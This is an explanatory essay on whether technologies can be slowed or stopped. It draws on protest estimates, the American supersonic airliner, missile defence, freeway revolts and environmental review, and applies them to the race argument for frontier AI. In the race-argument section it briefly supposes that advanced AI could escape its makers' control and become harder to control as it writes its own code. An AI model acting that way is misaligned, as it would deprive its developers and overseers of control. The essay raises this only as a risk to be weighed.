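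In 2023 he put annual funding for AI at around $100 billion, and it has grown a great deal since. Forecasts of 2026 capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft total more than seven times that figure, although some of that spending is not for AI.

### Guessing what protest contributed

Another exercise from 2023 tried to estimate the effect of protest itself. Its author, who had taken part in AI protests, looked at six fields where governments or institutions had held back: geoengineering, nuclear weapons, fossil fuels, nuclear power, the ozone-damaging chemicals called CFCs, and genetically modified (GM) crops. After two to four hours of reading on most of the cases, the author guessed how much protest, defined to include open letters and lobbying by campaign groups, had raised the probability of each result.

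The highest guess, 40 to 70 percentage points, was for Britain's tougher climate targets of 2019. The cancellation of a Harvard geoengineering experiment in Sweden was next, at 30 to 60 points, followed by Europe's halt to approvals of new GM crops in the late 1990s, at 30 to 50. The guess for Germany's exit from nuclear power was 10 to 30 points. Guesses for the international rules on CFCs were as low as 1 to 10, because scientists and the chemical industry's own interests accounted for much of that outcome.

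A reader pointed out a mistake in the first version of these estimates. The author had subtracted the probability of the result without protests from 100 per cent, which wrongly assumed that the result was certain with them. Suppose a ban had a 40 per cent chance without protests and a 60 per cent chance with them. The protests then contributed 20 percentage points, but the original method would give 60. The true contribution could be zero if the protests made no difference, or negative if they put politicians off. The author accepted this and redefined the estimates as the difference between the two probabilities.

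With the right definition, each estimate requires two guesses about things nobody can observe, so the ranges are wide and may still be too narrow. The six cases also share the selection problem, because they include only technologies that drew protests and were restrained. Their average would not show what a new protest movement should expect.

Another critic objected to the comparison because none of the six technologies had companies behind it that might spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, and politicians didn't see any of them as something a country needed in order to compete. The critic argued that AI is more like the railways. The author replied that large interests have lost before. A 2010 German law that extended the lives of nuclear plants was worth about €73 billion in extra profit to their owners, and the government reversed it the next year, after the Fukushima accident.

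The German example does show that a government can take a great deal of money away from an industry. The other main example, GM crops, is less convincing. Biotechnology companies spent over $140 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2003, but that was in the United States, where GM crops went ahead. American farmers now plant more than 70 million hectares of them, compared with less than 0.1 million in Europe. So even if AI resembles GM crops, the precedent is that one continent declined a technology while another adopted it.

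Whether railways are the better comparison depends on how much governments come to think they need the most capable AI, and counting past protests can't settle that. The dispute does show how much the answer depends on the choice of reference class. Before looking at AI at all, someone will expect protest to matter if they start with GM crops but not if they start with railways.

### What base rate to use

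These studies don't provide a base rate for how often attempts to slow a whole technology succeed. Calculating one would require a list of technologies that people tried to hold back, chosen regardless of how the attempts ended, and a rule for what counts as success. The AI Impacts cases, the six estimates and the 61 government systems all leave out attempts that failed. The government systems also concern particular agencies' use of software, not a whole technology.

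As a rough starting point, about one contested project in ten is cancelled, or perhaps one in six if opponents organise before construction. Over a quarter of contested projects are cancelled, suspended or delayed. These rates include projects that stopped for other reasons, so opposition itself stopped a smaller share.

Data centre projects might be stopped more or less often than that. A mine has to be near its ore and a dam has to be on a river, so their developers have good reason to fight for a particular site. A data centre developer can build elsewhere, so opponents may win more often, though each win does less to slow AI.

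The sites that Epoch AI follows hold about 44 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. If opponents had stopped 11 per cent of those sites, the world would have only about 5 per cent less capacity, assuming the stopped sites were of average size and developers did not rebuild elsewhere.

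## The claim that a technology is inevitable

A success rate of one in ten describes projects that could have gone either way. Many people think frontier AI is different because someone will build it no matter what others do. American aviation officials thought much the same about supersonic airliners in 1963, but Congress stopped funding the American one in 1971.

The word "inevitable" can cover three separate claims:

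- Someone will build the technology, sooner or later and somewhere.
- A particular country or company will build it on roughly the present schedule.
- The finished technology will look much as its promoters propose.

A person can be sure of the first claim and still doubt the other two. In 1956 an American motorway network of some kind was close to certain, since hardly anyone in Congress opposed it, but a road beside the French Quarter was not. People who want to slow a technology don't need to refute the first claim, because a delay or a safer design only requires one of the others to be false.

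### Technological momentum

The historian Thomas Hughes gave an influential account of why large systems come to look unstoppable. In *Networks of Power* (1983), he studied the growth of electricity networks. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) explains that he counted power companies, banks and factories as parts of the system, along with the generators and wires. He said that systems gain "technological momentum" as they grow.

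The Society Pages, a sociology site, defines momentum as the tendency of successful systems to become entrenched and harder to change. Companies have paid for factories that are useful only to the system, and engineers have spent their careers on it, so many people lose something if it changes direction. Its managers also try to control whatever might disrupt it. *Momentum*, an introduction to the idea from Simon Fraser University, gives the example of large companies that buy their smaller suppliers and try to control the unions.

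In this account, technologies are hard to stop because people have money and jobs at stake, not because of the machines themselves. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, Hughes (1991) told engineers that they had to master politics and economics to direct technical change. Momentum can also run out. Sovacool, Lovell and Ting argue in *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* that systems that have gone through Hughes's stages of growth may later face opposition, change their form or decline.

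A technology can succeed partly because people expect it to. Spinardi (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard*, takes this point from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied missile guidance. The approach everyone expects to succeed gets the money and improves, while the alternatives are neglected and don't improve. Looking back, people see its success as the natural path of progress.

Momentum is therefore a good reason to expect that a mature system will be hard to redirect, but a much weaker reason to expect that a proposed one will be built. Two American projects that had government backing and a foreign competitor illustrate the difference.

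### The supersonic airliner

In the early 1960s Britain and France were developing Concorde, an airliner that would fly at about twice the speed of sound, and the Soviet Union was working on its own, the Tu-144. *The Supersonic Transport* (Primack and von Hippel 1974) reports that the American aircraft industry, the Air Force and the aviation agencies were generally convinced that such aircraft were the next inevitable advance. Officials feared that foreign control of the market would hurt American prestige, the trade balance and one of the country's strongest industries. The airline Pan American then announced that it had options to buy six Concordes. In June 1963 President Kennedy committed the government to an American supersonic transport, or SST.

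The economic case was weak from the start. The Stanford Research Institute, which supplied the market estimates for Kennedy's proposal, had found "no economic justification" for the programme. Kennedy told Congress that the government might have to change or end the project if the engineers could not solve the technical problems, if the aircraft could not cover its costs, or if its sonic boom disturbed the public too much.

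A sonic boom is the bang people hear when the shock wave from an aircraft flying faster than sound reaches the ground. It can be heard along the aircraft's entire supersonic route, in a strip tens of miles wide. Engineers measure its strength as extra air pressure, in pounds per square foot. Kennedy's proposal set a limit of 1.5 pounds while the aircraft was cruising. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested public tolerance by exposing Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for five months, at an average of 1.3 pounds. More than 15,000 people complained and almost 5,000 claimed for damage such as broken windows, although 73 per cent of the residents polled thought they could learn to live with the noise.

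Boeing won the design contest with a wing that swung back in flight, but found the machinery to move it too heavy. The FAA then accepted a larger plane in its place. Its design weight was 750,000 pounds, more than twice Kennedy's figure, and its expected sonic boom was 2 pounds per square foot while cruising and 3.5 while accelerating.

*The Great Boomdoggle*, a business historian's study, divides the opposition into three phases. Until 1966 it came mostly from Bo Lundberg, a Swedish aviation expert. In 1967 the physicist William Shurcliff co-founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom, which he ran from home in his spare time. The league had about 4,000 members and sent newspapers maps of the "bang zones" where people would hear regular booms. In 1970 and 1971, environmental groups worked together as the Coalition Against the SST.

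By then the government's own advisers had turned against the project. President Nixon ordered two reviews when he took office in 1969. One panel found that the foreign threat was not materialising, because Concorde would be noisy and expensive to run. A group of outside experts under the physicist Richard Garwin recommended that the government stop funding the aircraft. Nixon went ahead anyway that September, saying he wanted the United States to keep leading the world in air transport. He made one concession, a promise from his Transportation Secretary, John Volpe, that the SST would not fly supersonically over the United States. Volpe had cancelled the New Orleans riverfront road two months earlier.

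Congress approved the money easily in 1969, but not for much longer. The later votes come from Primack and von Hippel, the Harvard Crimson's *Senate Defeats SST* (1971) and The Press' *S.S.T. Vote* (1971):

| Vote | For the SST | Against |
|---|---|---|
| House, May 1970 | 176 | 172 |
| Senate, December 1970 | 41 | 52 |
| House, March 1971 | 204 | 215 |
| Senate, March 1971 | 46 | 51 |
| Senate, on reviving the project, May 1971 | 37 | 58 |

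The government had spent nearly $1 billion on the SST. The March votes were close enough that they could have gone the other way. According to Time's *How the SST Died*, supporters went into the Senate vote believing that two wavering Republicans could produce a tie, which Vice-President Spiro Agnew was ready to break in their favour.

Accounts of the campaign differ on why it succeeded. *The Great Boomdoggle*, which draws on archives and interviews with activists, argues that the sonic boom was the key to the opponents' victory. Primack and von Hippel think the noise and pollution brought the aircraft to national attention, but that Congress withdrew funding mainly because it had better uses for the money. Economists as far apart as Milton Friedman and John Kenneth Galbraith had published statements against the project. George Eads, an economist at Princeton, drew a map showing that most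 states would pay more in taxes for the SST than they would receive in contracts.

But protests over noise also made an already poor investment worse. The FAA had based many of its forecasts on supersonic flights over land. Once the public refused to accept sonic booms, airlines could have used the aircraft's supersonic speed only over oceans, and fewer of them would have wanted to buy it.

The claim that someone would build a supersonic airliner was correct, but neither the Soviet Tu-144 nor the Anglo-French Concorde was a commercial success. The Tu-144 carried passengers for only about seven months, in 1977 and 1978. Fourteen Concordes entered airline service, all with British Airways and Air France, and the last retired in 2003. The United States also hurt these foreign competitors in 1973, when the FAA banned all civil supersonic flight over the country.

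That ban may soon end. An executive order of 6 June 2025 directed the FAA to repeal it. The agency's proposed replacement, *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), would allow supersonic flights whose boom at ground level is no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot, about a twelfth of the average in Oklahoma City. The public comment period closed on 17 August 2026, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) reported that the rule was still pending later that month. A second rule will cover noise at take-off and landing, and the FAA aims to finish both by mid-2027, according to its page *Supersonic Flight*.

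When the FAA announced its proposal, the chief executive of Boom, which is developing a supersonic airliner, called a revival "now inevitable" (Flying Magazine, 2026). If he is right, supersonic travel will return more than fifty years after Congress rejected it, with a much quieter boom than people in 1971 would have faced. Opponents of the SST could count that as a success even though the technology survived.

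### Sentinel and Safeguard

With missile defence, the United States faced a more threatening rival. By the mid-1960s the Soviet Union was installing a basic anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system around Moscow, designed to shoot down incoming nuclear warheads. Robert McNamara, the US Defense Secretary, opposed a large American equivalent because he thought it would cost more than it was worth and lead the Soviets to build more missiles. President Johnson overruled him in 1967, partly for fear that Republicans would accuse him during the 1968 election of leaving an "ABM gap". The compromise was Sentinel, a limited system that McNamara justified as protection against China.

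Sentinel's main interceptor, the Spartan, carried a nuclear warhead and had a range of about 400 miles, so it didn't need to be near the cities it protected. Two senior Pentagon officials still put many of the sites near cities, which would have made the system easier to expand later. Eight of the first ten areas the Army named for survey were near major cities. One of the officials, Daniel Fink, later said he "just didn't foresee the outcry of the cities" (Primack and von Hippel, *Stopping Sentinel*, 1974).

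In Seattle the Army chose an old fort for the base, on land the city had planned to turn into a park. Scientists from the University of Washington briefed the mayor and residents on the risk of an accidental explosion and the likelihood that the base would make the city a target. By autumn 1968 the objectors ranged from the local Audubon Society, a conservation group, to the Junior Chamber of Commerce. In December the Army moved the site across the water to Bainbridge Island, where residents also opposed it.

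Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory warned people near Chicago about the missiles. At a meeting in the suburb of Westchester, where the Army was considering the town dump as a site, all but about 25 of nearly 400 people voted against the missiles. "We'd rather have the dump," one resident said. Nine days later the Army announced that it would build near Libertyville, north of the city. In 1969 a congressman told a House hearing that an Army colonel had since conceded that a Wisconsin site about 125 miles away would protect Chicago just as well.

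These arguments over sites changed the politics of the whole system. Congress had pressed for missile defence for years, and Time's *The ABM* noted that the issue caused little excitement until the Army started choosing suburban land. In February 1969 Nixon's Defense Secretary, Melvin Laird, halted Sentinel for a review. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that the aim was "to pull the teeth of public criticism".

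On 14 March Nixon announced a redesigned system, Safeguard, with up to twelve sites. The first two would protect American missile bases in Montana and North Dakota instead of cities. Spinardi finds that the technical changes were slight, and the National Security Archive describes the two systems' missions as essentially the same. Suburban protesters had got rid of the missiles near their homes, but the government kept its programme.

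Opposition in the Senate still nearly ended the program. An aide had told Nixon that Sentinel had no chance of passing and that even its replacement, Safeguard, would lose by 58 votes to 42 without a huge effort. Former presidential science advisers testified that the technology would not work well or would accelerate the arms race. On 6 August 1969 the senators split 50–50 on a key vote, and Vice President Agnew broke the tie in favor of Safeguard. A year later, an attempt to remove $322.2 million for further sites failed by 47 votes to 52, according to Voteview.

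Diplomacy then reduced the programme. Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty on 26 May 1972, after two and a half years of negotiation (Lang, 2017, *Senate ratifies ABM Treaty*). It limited each country to two sites, and a 1974 amendment reduced that to one. The United States finished only the North Dakota site, which became fully operational on 28 September 1975. Congress voted almost immediately to shut it down, and the Army took it out of service in February 1976. The system had cost over $30 billion in 2010 prices.

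Spinardi treats this as strong evidence against the idea that military technology develops unstoppable momentum. Safeguard's opponents had firmly believed in such momentum. In 1969 one of them, Adam Yarmolinsky, warned that starting production would release powerful forces pushing for expansion. To explain why that didn't happen, Spinardi draws on the political scientist William Walker, who argues that government projects depend on political commitment, and that contracts or treaties make the commitment hard to break. The political commitment to Safeguard was shallow. Its supporters couldn't agree whether it was meant to protect missiles from the Soviets or people from the Chinese.

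In this case too, the idea lasted after the project ended. The United States approved a new national missile defence in 2002, after 26 years without one.

### The race argument for AI

The argument that frontier AI is inevitable usually runs like this:

1. The most capable AI will be enormously valuable, commercially and militarily, to whoever has it.
2. Several companies, in more than one country, are able to build it.
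3. They cannot make an agreement to hold back that anyone could enforce.
4. So a company or country that holds back will not prevent the technology. It will only hand the lead to a competitor.

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, argued in *The Coming Wave* (2023) that "proliferation is the default" for general-purpose technologies, and that national rivalry, openly published research and the size of the rewards all encourage the spread of AI. In his view, "saying no, perhaps even just slowing down" is not an option. His claim is mostly that the technology will spread, the first of the three meanings of "inevitable". It doesn't follow that every developer must keep to its present schedule, and the book itself recommends using choke points, such as the few companies able to make advanced chips, to gain time.

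Governments have also adopted the language of competition. The Trump administration, for example, called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental work. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, signed the statement. Their demand makes sense only if premise 3 is false.

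In *Paths Untaken*, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas (2022) disputes the history behind the argument. He lists technologies that governments delayed or abandoned, although people at the time often thought them inevitable. They include nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons, a Soviet computer network, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered. He thinks people underestimate how often governments do this because unbuilt weapons are less well known than those that states built. People also tend to assume that an abandoned project could never have worked.

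In the cases Maas studied, restraint was easier when a technology needed years of work before it earned anything, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He thought in 2022 that these conditions were weak or missing for AI. Since then the first condition has weakened further, because developers now sell each generation of models while they work on the next. Public dislike has grown, at least near data centres.

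Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, the group behind the case studies that Korzekwa summarised, challenged premise 4 in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). In an ordinary arms race, a side gains something by getting ahead. If advanced AI is likely to escape its makers' control, the side that gets there first may lose along with everybody else, so even a selfish country has no reason to rush. The case for racing therefore depends on how likely loss of control is and how much a delay would reduce that risk. Grace also objects to the assumption that people in other countries cannot see the danger. If the evidence can persuade an American researcher, it can probably persuade a Chinese one.

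### The premises and the two cases

The SST and missile defence are weak guides to the value of AI. The SST's promoters described a market that their own consultants doubted, and experts doubted from the beginning that missile defence would work. Frontier AI has paying customers, and the big technology companies are building data centres mostly at their own expense. Their spending reflects what they expect to earn, and they could be wrong, but it is a much better sign of value than a government subsidy.

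Primack and von Hippel noticed that supporters of the SST defended the idea of a supersonic passenger plane, while critics attacked the aircraft Boeing was designing. Much of the case for AI similarly rests on what the technology may eventually do, such as curing diseases. Delaying one model, or testing it for longer, mostly affects when those benefits arrive.

The United States stopped both programmes even though its rivals continued with theirs. Britain, France and the Soviet Union built supersonic airliners, and the Soviets kept their missile defences around Moscow. Competition in AI is closer, since the best Chinese models are only some months behind the American ones, and American developers also compete with each other. In 1971 Congress could end the whole American supersonic airliner effort by refusing to pay for one aircraft, but no single funding vote would end American AI development.

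The ABM Treaty is the strongest evidence against the premise that rivals cannot agree. Two countries with thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at each other accepted limits on a technology that both had started to build. An agreement on AI would be harder to reach. The treaty needed only two parties, satellites could see the launch sites and their radars, and neither government gave up much, because both had reason to doubt that the defences were worth the money.

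Some of this carries over to AI, since satellites can see large data centres too. But inspectors checking an agreement about training could struggle to tell what the chips inside are doing, as Korzekwa pointed out. Supporters of the race can also argue that the United States got its agreement by staying in it. The Soviets signed after Congress had voted to build Safeguard, and the system's defenders argued at the time that Nixon needed something to trade.

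The United States lost little by stopping its supersonic transport (SST) program. Concorde had the supersonic market to itself, but that market was very small. In the SST hearings, Eads reminded Congress that it had faced a similar request after the Second World War, when Britain was developing the first jet airliner, the Comet. The Comet did come first, but it was expensive to run and several broke up in flight. American manufacturers went on to dominate jet travel with later designs.

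A lead in AI could be worth much more than that. AI already writes much of its developers' code and does some of their research, so a company that is ahead may be able to use its models to extend its lead. If it can, a developer could lose far more from a pause of a few months than the United States lost over Concorde. If the same process makes the models harder to control, Grace's objection also becomes stronger. Neither historical case is evidence for one possibility over the other, because neither technology could improve itself or escape its owner.

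Both cases also ended in restraint, which is why people remember them as answers to the race argument. The hydrogen bomb is the obvious case in that argument's favour. In 1949 a committee of scientists chaired by Robert Oppenheimer advised the US government against a crash programme to build one, but President Truman rejected the advice. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union had a comparable weapon by 1955. Soviet scientists had begun their own work before Truman decided, so American restraint alone would probably not have prevented a Soviet bomb, though it might have delayed one.

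## Veto points in the halted projects

Opponents of freeways and reactors who won had usually found a council, a court or a minister whose agreement the builders needed. Many opponents began without one, speaking at hearings and writing reports while the work went ahead. Robert Oppenheimer's committee was in the same position on the hydrogen bomb because it could only advise against it, whereas Congress could refuse to fund the supersonic airliner.

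### Veto points and veto players

A veto point is a stage at which a project needs a particular body's agreement to go ahead. Immergut (1990), in *Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results*, used the idea to explain why doctors in Sweden, France and Switzerland had different success in opposing government plans to expand public health insurance and control doctors' incomes. The Swedish doctors lost the most. In 1969 Sweden put its hospital doctors on salaries and ended their right to see private patients, while Swiss politicians had still not managed to pass national health insurance by 1970. Yet the Swedish doctors had seemed best placed to win, because they were scarce, with one for every 1,120 people in 1959 against one for every 710 in Switzerland, and nearly all of them belonged to a single association.

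Immergut argues that a proposal must pass a series of decisions, and that countries differ in where opponents can block it. In Sweden one party controlled both houses of parliament, so a cabinet decision was very unlikely to fail later. French governments after the war had no stable majority, so doctors with friends in parliament had a chance to block legislation. Swiss opponents could force a referendum even after parliament had voted. On this view, the Swiss doctors owed their success more to the referendum than to their numbers, money or prestige.

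Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, shifted attention from the stages of a decision to the people or bodies who decide at each stage. A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Change becomes harder as veto players become more numerous, further apart in their views, and more united internally. Counting them can therefore mislead, since two chambers that always agree are no more of an obstacle than one. A veto point also blocks change only if somebody is able to use it. *Veto Points Revisited* (2021), which compares health reforms in Slovakia and Hungary, argues that an opposition's ability to use veto points against a government depends on how stable its ties are with other parties and with voters.

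A public hearing is not a veto point. The 1968 rule required two hearings on Interstate routes, but officials could approve a route over residents' objections. Hearings still help opponents, who meet each other there and put facts on record that a court may read later.

Veto points protect whatever already exists. In the freeway fights, a new road was a change, so every body that could refuse it helped the neighbours who opposed it. But the Interstate programme became law in 1956, and from then on veto points protected it from people who wanted to end the whole system. That would have taken another act of Congress, which the House, the Senate and normally the president would all have had to accept.

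### Approvals in series

If a project needs twenty approvals, one after another, and each is independently 95 per cent likely, its chance of getting them all is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent. It would fail almost two times in three even though no approver was hostile. If each approval were 99 per cent likely, the chance would be 82 per cent, and at 90 per cent it would be 12 per cent.

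The political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky popularised this sort of calculation in *Implementation* (1973), their book about a federal jobs programme in Oakland, California. They counted some 70 separate agreements that the programme needed. Even if each independently had a 95 per cent chance of being reached, the chance of securing all 70 would be under 3 per cent.

Real projects do better than this, partly because approvals are not independent. A popular mayor or a federal grant covering 90 per cent of the cost can win over many officials at once. The calculation also assumes that every refusal is final. If the builder can revise a rejected application and try once more with the same odds, a stage fails only when both attempts fail, which happens one time in 400. This raises the chance of passing all twenty stages to about 95 per cent. The builder still meets one refusal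 on average, so the project will probably be finished late.

Builders also benefit from having a choice of sites, which freeway planners mostly lacked. If there are five possible sites and each needs its own twenty approvals at the original odds, the chance that at least one site gets them all is about 89 per cent.

### San Francisco: the power to close streets

In 1947 California raised its petrol tax by half and shifted its highway programme towards freeways running directly into cities. In 1951 San Francisco's planning commission approved the city's part of the scheme, a rough grid of 25 miles of elevated road. *Captain Blake versus the Highwaymen* (Johnson, 2008) traces what happened to the plan after that.

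The state's engineers had little reason to worry about city opinion, because a state commission chose the routes, the fuel tax supplied the money, and a powerful state senate committee protected the programme. Before construction began on the Embarcadero Freeway, a double-decked waterfront road that the city demolished decades later, the city's arts commission and a local housing association proposed other designs. The state parks commission also threatened to withhold money for a park beside the road. The state dismissed each suggestion as too expensive, too slow or unlikely to qualify for federal aid, and broke ground in late 1956.

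However, a freeway through a built-up city has to close streets. Under a 1953 amendment to California's highway code, the state could not close a city street for a freeway, even indirectly, without an agreement with the city council. The state's attorney general interpreted this as giving the city a veto.

The California Court of Appeal's *Armas v. City of Oakland* (1960) established that this veto belonged to the elected city council, not to individual property owners. Oakland's council had agreed to let the state close 33 streets, and local taxpayers sued because it had skipped the notice and hearing that older street-closing laws required. The court ruled that the highway code let the council consent without either.

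On 11 June 1956 San Francisco's supervisors, the city's elected council, voted 8–3 to cancel a planned Western Freeway. William Blake, who chaired their streets committee, had held hearings on it that year after many complaints from the neighbourhoods in its path. Mayor George Christopher vetoed the resolution but also ordered a study of ways to save more homes.

By the end of 1958 the state had drawn up a plan for 12,500 miles of freeways and expressways, almost a third the length of the Interstate system, including all 25 of San Francisco's miles. At a hearing in January 1959 the supervisors voted against the Western Freeway and four others, a total of 18.3 miles. This time the vote was unanimous, so the mayor could not veto it. By then more than 30,000 people had signed petitions. Accounts differ on the date and the number of routes. Johnson dates the vote to 23 January, the website California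 Highways dates the resolution to 27 January, and Streetsblog San Francisco's *Revisiting the San Francisco Freeway Revolt* (2009) counts seven cancelled routes out of ten.

State officials warned that $337 million in federal and state aid was at stake. Randolph Collier, the state senator who wrote the 1947 law, complained of "clownish politicians". But he and the engineers could not simply build the freeways, and the city spent the next three and a half years reviewing the plan. A citizens' committee broke up in less than a year because its members could not agree. City staff then proposed restoring two of the five freeways, but the state disliked that plan too because it postponed the road to the Golden Gate Bridge, which the state wanted most. In March 1966, after further state proposals, the supervisors voted six to five to reject the last two big freeways. Johnson puts the cost of the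 revolt at about $200 million in lost federal aid, almost $1 billion in 2008 dollars.

The law alone does not explain this. Johnson points out that other cities also had power over their streets, and Oakland's council had the same veto under the same code. She thinks San Francisco differed because its leaders had already spent years quarrelling with the state's engineers. In the 1940s they had fought a second bridge beside the Bay Bridge, and in 1949 the mayor persuaded the US Senate to refuse California the right to cross military land for it. The fight over the Embarcadero Freeway followed. *San Francisco Freeway Revolt* (1971), an engineers' review, adds that planners had never consulted the local groups that later formed citywide alliances. Even so, one supervisor could have reversed the result in 1966 by changing sides.

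### Washington: a court against a congressman

Residents of Washington, D.C., could not rely on a council like San Francisco's, because the president appointed their mayor and council until the mid-1970s and Congress controlled the city's budget. The freeway plans included 38 miles of Interstate, with an inner loop that would have destroyed 65,000 homes by Mohl's count. They also included the Three Sisters Bridge, which would have carried a new Interstate over the Potomac beside Georgetown.

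In February 1968 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that officials could not build the bridge or several other roads until they followed the city's planning laws, which required public hearings. Congress responded in August with a clause in that year's highway act ordering the city to build them regardless of any court decision. City planners nevertheless adopted a plan without the bridge, and in early 1969 the Department of Transportation dropped the bridge project.

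William Natcher, a Kentucky congressman, chaired the subcommittee that handled the city's budget. He held back money for Metro, the planned subway, until work on the freeways began. In August 1969 the council gave in and voted for the bridge, amid uproar in the chamber, and the department revived the project. Construction started within weeks, and police arrested protesters at the site.

The appeals court ruled in 1970 that Congress had not excused the bridge from ordinary federal highway law, and a trial judge stopped the work that summer. In October 1971 the appeals court found that Transportation Secretary Volpe had approved the bridge without meeting several legal requirements, including those protecting parkland. Chief Judge David Bazelon also wrote that Natcher's pressure would have been enough on its own to invalidate the approval. The law allowed Volpe to weigh traffic, cost and parks,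 but not the fate of the subway money. The court told him to decide again on the merits.

The ruling delayed the bridge without forbidding it, and Congress could have overruled the court. When the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1972, Chief Justice Warren Burger remarked that Congress was free to make its wishes clearer, and even to bar the courts from reviewing them. But during the delay, the politicians who wanted the bridge had lost their main means of forcing it through, because the House voted in December 1971 to release the Metro money against Natcher's wishes. A newspaper survey from April 1974, which the Federal Highway Administration's *The D.C. Freeway Revolt and the Coming of Metro* reproduces, found the department still studying the bridge and apparently "in no hurry to reach a conclusion". The bridge was never built.

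### Memphis: section 4(f) and the Supreme Court

Section 4(f) of the 1966 act that created the Department of Transportation gave parks a protection that houses did not have. The secretary could approve a project that used public parkland only if there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative to using the land and the project included all possible planning to limit the harm. Mohl traces the wording to Senator Ralph Yarborough of Texas, who was angry about a planned expressway through Brackenridge Park in San Antonio.

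Interstate 40 was supposed to cross Overton Park in Memphis, a 342-acre city park with a zoo and an old forest. The six-lane road would have taken 26 acres and cut the zoo off from the rest of the park. Transportation Secretary John Volpe approved the route and design in November 1969 without explaining why no other route would do. A small group called Citizens to Preserve Overton Park sued. Two lower courts ruled for the government after reading sworn statements that officials had prepared for the lawsuit.

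The Supreme Court reversed the lower courts on 2 March 1971 in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe*. Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the Court, interpreted the statute strictly. An alternative route is feasible if engineers can soundly build it, and it is not imprudent just because it costs more or displaces more people. A route through a park is nearly always cheaper and rarely displaces anyone, so the statute would protect nothing if those considerations counted as much as preserving the park. The secretary could use the park only if the alternatives involved truly unusual problems or extraordinary cost or disruption.

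Marshall also wrote that judges reviewing such a decision should look carefully at whether the secretary acted within the law and considered the right factors, but should not replace his judgement with their own. They had to base this review on the documents he had when he decided, and sworn statements made later were not an adequate substitute. So the Court sent the case back to the trial judge without ruling on whether the road could go through the park.

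After a trial of about five weeks, the judge returned the decision to Volpe. In January 1973 Volpe announced that he could not rule out a feasible and prudent alternative, which meant he could not approve the route. Tennessee sued to make him say which alternative he preferred, and lost. The state then spent years proposing tunnels and sunken roads that were either too harmful or too expensive. In January 1981 Governor Lamar Alexander asked to withdraw the segment, and the department agreed. By then, contractors had cleared hundreds of homes along the route to the park. Interstate 40 now runs around the north of the city on what had been part of the beltway.

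The Secretary of Transportation held the veto over the Interstate through Overton Park. No court ever banned the road, but the Supreme Court's ruling made it very hard for him to approve it. Opponents of the same Interstate in Nashville, where it ran through a Black neighbourhood, had no comparable statute to rely on and lost their suit.

The protection also lasted only as long as Congress wanted it to. The San Antonio expressway had prompted section 4(f), but in 1973 Congress ended the federal role in the project, which took it outside the law, and Texas used state money to build it across the city's parkland. Mohl nevertheless counts San Antonio among the cities that got a road moved.

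### Environmental review

President Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act on 1 January 1970. The act requires federal agencies to publish a detailed statement of the likely effects and the alternatives before taking any major action that would significantly affect the environment, including giving licences or grants to other people's projects. It gives nobody the power to refuse a project because the statement predicts severe damage. The agency can still approve the project as long as the statement is adequate.

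Opponents of a nuclear plant at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, showed how much trouble the duty to write an environmental statement could cause. The Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed reactors, had told its hearing boards that they could ignore environmental questions unless somebody raised them. It also accepted other agencies' certificates on matters such as water pollution. In July 1971 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that these rules made "a mockery of the Act" and that the commission had to weigh the environmental costs itself at every important stage, whether or not anyone objected.

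The commission rewrote its rules instead of appealing, and reactor licensing slowed almost to a halt for about eighteen months while its staff prepared the new statements. The two Calvert Cliffs reactors opened in 1975 and 1977 and are still running. Their opponents won only a delay, but the ruling held up dozens of plants at once while utilities owed interest on money they had already borrowed.

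A city council can reject a freeway simply because members dislike it, but a court reviewing an environmental impact statement could only find a fault in the statement and stop work until the agency corrected it. Opponents could then look for another fault. Each round took months or years and cost the developer money, and some projects did not survive the delays.

Interstate 66 in northern Virginia was built despite objections from several federal agencies, which could comment on the project but left the decision to the secretary of transportation. In early 1974 the White House's environmental council and the Environmental Protection Agency both opposed the road, and the housing department expressed grave concern about 161 households that would have to move. Staff at the Department of Transportation wrote a report doubting that the road was lawful, but the Federal Highway Administration's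 history quotes a department official who pointed out that the staff did not make the decision.

The Interior Department argued that some of them could block the road, not just comment on it. The road needed 36.6 acres of parkland that could change use only with the consent of the county board, the state and the federal planning commission for the capital. The department predicted that two of the three would never agree. Even so, Transportation Secretary William Coleman, who had rejected the road in 1975, approved a smaller version in January 1977, with four lanes instead of as many as eight and a rail line in the middle. The road opened in 1982.

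Congress, the courts and the White House have since weakened environmental review. In 2023 Congress set deadlines, normally two years for a full statement and one year for a shorter assessment. The largest change came from the Supreme Court in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided on 29 May 2025. The case concerned an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah. The federal rail regulator had approved the railway after writing a statement of about 3,600 pages, but an appeals court struck down the approval, ruling that the regulator had not properly studied the extra drilling and refining the railway would encourage.

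All eight justices who took part sided with the railway. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, called the act "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock". Judges must defer substantially to the agency on how much detail to include and which effects to study, and an agency need not examine separate projects that its own project might lead to. A flaw in the statement is no longer automatically a reason to cancel the approval. The other three justices reached the same result on narrower grounds.

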